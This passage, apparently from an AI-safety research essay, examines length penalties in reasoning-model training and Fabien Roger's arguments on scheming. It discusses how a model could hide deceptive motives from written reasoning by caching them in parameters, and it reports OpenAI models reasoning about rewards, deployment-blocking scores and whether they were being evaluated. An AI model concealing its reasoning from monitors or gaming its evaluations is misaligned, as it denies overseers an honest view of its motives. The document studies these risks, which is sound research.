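They changed the rescaling, allowed larger increases in the probability of rare tokens, and replaced questions whose responses all earned the same reward. They applied this procedure to DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model that had learned to reason from a larger one. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its average response fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens. Accuracy rose on all five, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. But the model also received 450 steps of extra training on competition problems, which could have raised its accuracy regardless of response length.

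*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested the same finished model and reported less favourable results. On the two benchmarks where the original model wrote the longest responses, more than 13,000 tokens on average, accuracy fell by 2.9 and 3.8 points. On two others, it rose by 1.6 and 1.1 points. The shorter reasoning seems to have been adequate for most problems but to have reduced accuracy on the hardest.

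A limit of this kind changed behaviour well below 4,000 tokens. On one benchmark, the average response fell from 3,999 tokens before training to 1,634 afterwards. Response lengths vary, and a model that typically writes 3,900 tokens will often exceed the limit and lose its reward, so shorter responses are safer. Top-k routing creates no such incentive to stay below the limit, because a token can never use more than k experts and be penalized for it.

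Liu and colleagues observed that response length fell quickly at first, then gradually rose again once responses fitted the limit, as the model made fuller use of the 4,000 tokens. The scarcity argument predicts this pattern for a budget on whole answers. When the researchers did not replace easy questions, length levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, apparently because short responses to those questions dominated the training data.

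Extra tokens do not always help, however. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared methods for controlling length and found that accuracy often rises with length up to a peak, then levels off or declines. Beyond the peak, more tokens do not improve accuracy and may lower it, so a length penalty can remove tokens without reducing accuracy. Before the peak, removing tokens loses some correct answers. Liu and colleagues likewise found that once they had improved the optimization, different penalties mostly traded accuracy for shorter outputs.

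### Whether the work disappears or moves into forward passes

Since k and the number of layers stay fixed, a response with 69% fewer tokens executes about 69% fewer operations in the experts. But the model could now be doing some of the work it used to write out inside the remaining forward passes. No pass can execute more operations than before, so this is possible only if some of the operations in each pass weren't needed before. The model would then have learned to make better use of the operations in each pass, without necessarily finding an algorithm that needs fewer of them.

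Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that much of the missing text was unhelpful. They counted each block of text separated by blank lines as a step. On the 2024 AIME problems, correct responses fell from 245 steps to 108, while wrong responses fell from 736 to 131. Accuracy was near 55% before and after, so wrong responses account for almost four fifths of the reduction. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a check or a new approach, fell from 361 to 81 per wrong response. A model can save computation by stopping failed attempts early, even without a faster way to solve the problem.

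Correct responses also became shorter, and the reason is less clear. The original model may have repeated checks that rarely found an error. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) supports this possibility. It measures how much each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and penalizes the least useful steps most. Responses became 64.3% shorter on average, while accuracy improved by 5.7% relative to the original model. But a step can have little measured value either because it was never useful or because the model had already done the same work internally.

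The small Llama model's accuracy fell by a third, which is evidence that its forward passes did not fully take over the omitted arithmetic. Fifty training steps may have been too few for the model to learn to do that work internally. Sheffield and colleagues mention methods that deliberately train a model to compute several written steps in one pass. These methods don't make the pass deeper, so they can only use capacity the model already had.

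A researcher could separate the explanations by testing the model without any written reasoning, before and after training with the penalty. If the work had moved into forward passes, the model should answer more questions correctly after training. Practice on mathematics might also improve direct answers, so a control model would need the same training without the penalty. If the penalty had only removed redundant text, the two models should do about equally well.

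The difference matters for deception. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens about why it should appear cooperative. A length penalty discourages those tokens, but the model could reduce the penalty by storing the conclusion in its parameters, as in Hubinger's objection about caching, or by repeating a shorter version of the reasoning within a forward pass. The response would then be shorter, but the motive would be harder to see.

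### Slack in reasoning training

In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, the alignment researcher Fabien Roger guesses that speed costs didn't matter for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Scheming here means performing well in training to protect long-term goals. Carlsmith's estimate of ten steps out of 10,000 assumed the reasoning had to fit into one forward pass. A model that writes thousands of tokens has many more steps available, and Roger thinks R1's training left it enough room to consider plans for taking over.

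Roger proposes taking a model that writes a short section of scheming at the start of its reasoning and giving it about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received, with a mild length penalty. He predicts with 75% probability that the scheming would survive. He attributes this to slack in the training and GRPO's poor exploration of alternatives. He had not run the experiment, and he notes that he is often more confident in the general claim than in the result of a specific test.

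Exploration matters so much because a small gain in reward is hard to distinguish from random variation when few responses achieve it. Suppose the section has 100 tokens and no effect on accuracy, and the penalty is 0.00001 per token. Omitting the section then raises the reward by 0.001. At 50% accuracy, the difference between right and wrong answers gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.5. If 1% of responses omitted the section, training would need about 250,000 of them, or 25 million responses in total, before the gain was as large as the typical random difference in average reward between responses with and without the section. Liu and colleagues used about 3.7 million responses over 450 steps.

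If half the responses omitted the section, one million would be enough. If none did, the algorithm would have no responses without the section to compare against, so even a large penalty could not remove it entirely. The penalty could still shorten the section gradually if its length varied between responses.

An effect on accuracy would be easier to detect. If the section distracted the model and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, omitting it would raise the reward by about 0.01, and if 1% of responses omitted it, about 250,000 responses would be enough to detect the difference. The slowdown from the extra tokens could thus be negligible while the indirect loss of performance still mattered. Roger's prediction depends on scheming having almost no effect on the quality of the answers.

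### Whether short and long reasoning share traits

Even with no limit on tokens, Roger thinks the limits of a single forward pass might influence longer reasoning. He argues that powerful scheming probably needs more serial steps than one pass contains, so it should be rare in answers given with little or no written reasoning. The same parameters produce these answers and the long reasoning. Training could in principle give a model a different character in each situation, but he expects the characters to be similar unless there is strong pressure to make them differ. He thinks the connection is stronger in some newer models, such as DeepSeek V3.1, which use the same parameters with and without a reasoning mode.

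From this he also predicts, with 80% probability, that teaching a model to behave well without reasoning but scheme when it reasons will take at least 1.5 times as many training examples as teaching only the good behaviour without reasoning. If so, developers could select against scheming to some extent by training short answers. The argument applies only indirectly to top-k routing, because it concerns a limit on serial steps, which k hardly affects.

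Roger's other main reason is that models learn to reason mostly from human text. Reinforcement learning adds relatively little information, so he expects the written steps to stay close to the ways people solve problems, and people who try hard at mathematics are rarely scheming. As evidence, he notes that scheming doesn't appear in the written reasoning of models like R1 in ordinary training environments. Based on these arguments and others about rewards, he puts the probability of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold at about 15%, down from about 25%.

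A commenter who had co-written a study of OpenAI's reasoning models disputed the evidence. One model from late in capabilities training wrote at great length about what the reward might be, and its reasoning became harder to read as training continued. The commenter thought R1 did not scheme because it had no hidden long-term goals yet, and that this could change once developers train models on longer tasks. If so, the similarity between short and long reasoning is reassuring only while neither contains such goals.

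Roger replied that the examples came from environments whose prompts pointed towards rule-breaking or deception, and he restricted his claim to ordinary training environments. The critic answered that some of the tests gave the model no goal. In one, the model only found documentation implying that high scores would block its deployment. Roger accepted this as one of the larger pieces of evidence for scheming, but it did not change his overall view much, because he expects deception to decline when the deceptive option is less obvious. He also conceded that he was not very confident about OpenAI's o3 outside such environments.

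OpenAI has since described elaborate "metagaming", or reasoning about how a task is evaluated and rewarded, by the end of capabilities training. In some scenarios, this reasoning was so involved that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training or in an alignment evaluation. The published examples come from the same experimental series as the model in the critic's comment, so they are not independent evidence. They are compatible with Roger's claim that training leaves room for long strategic reasoning. But such reasoning may also have survived because it increased reward. In that case, it would not depend on that room, and a mild length penalty would remove it only if the penalty exceeded the reward it added.
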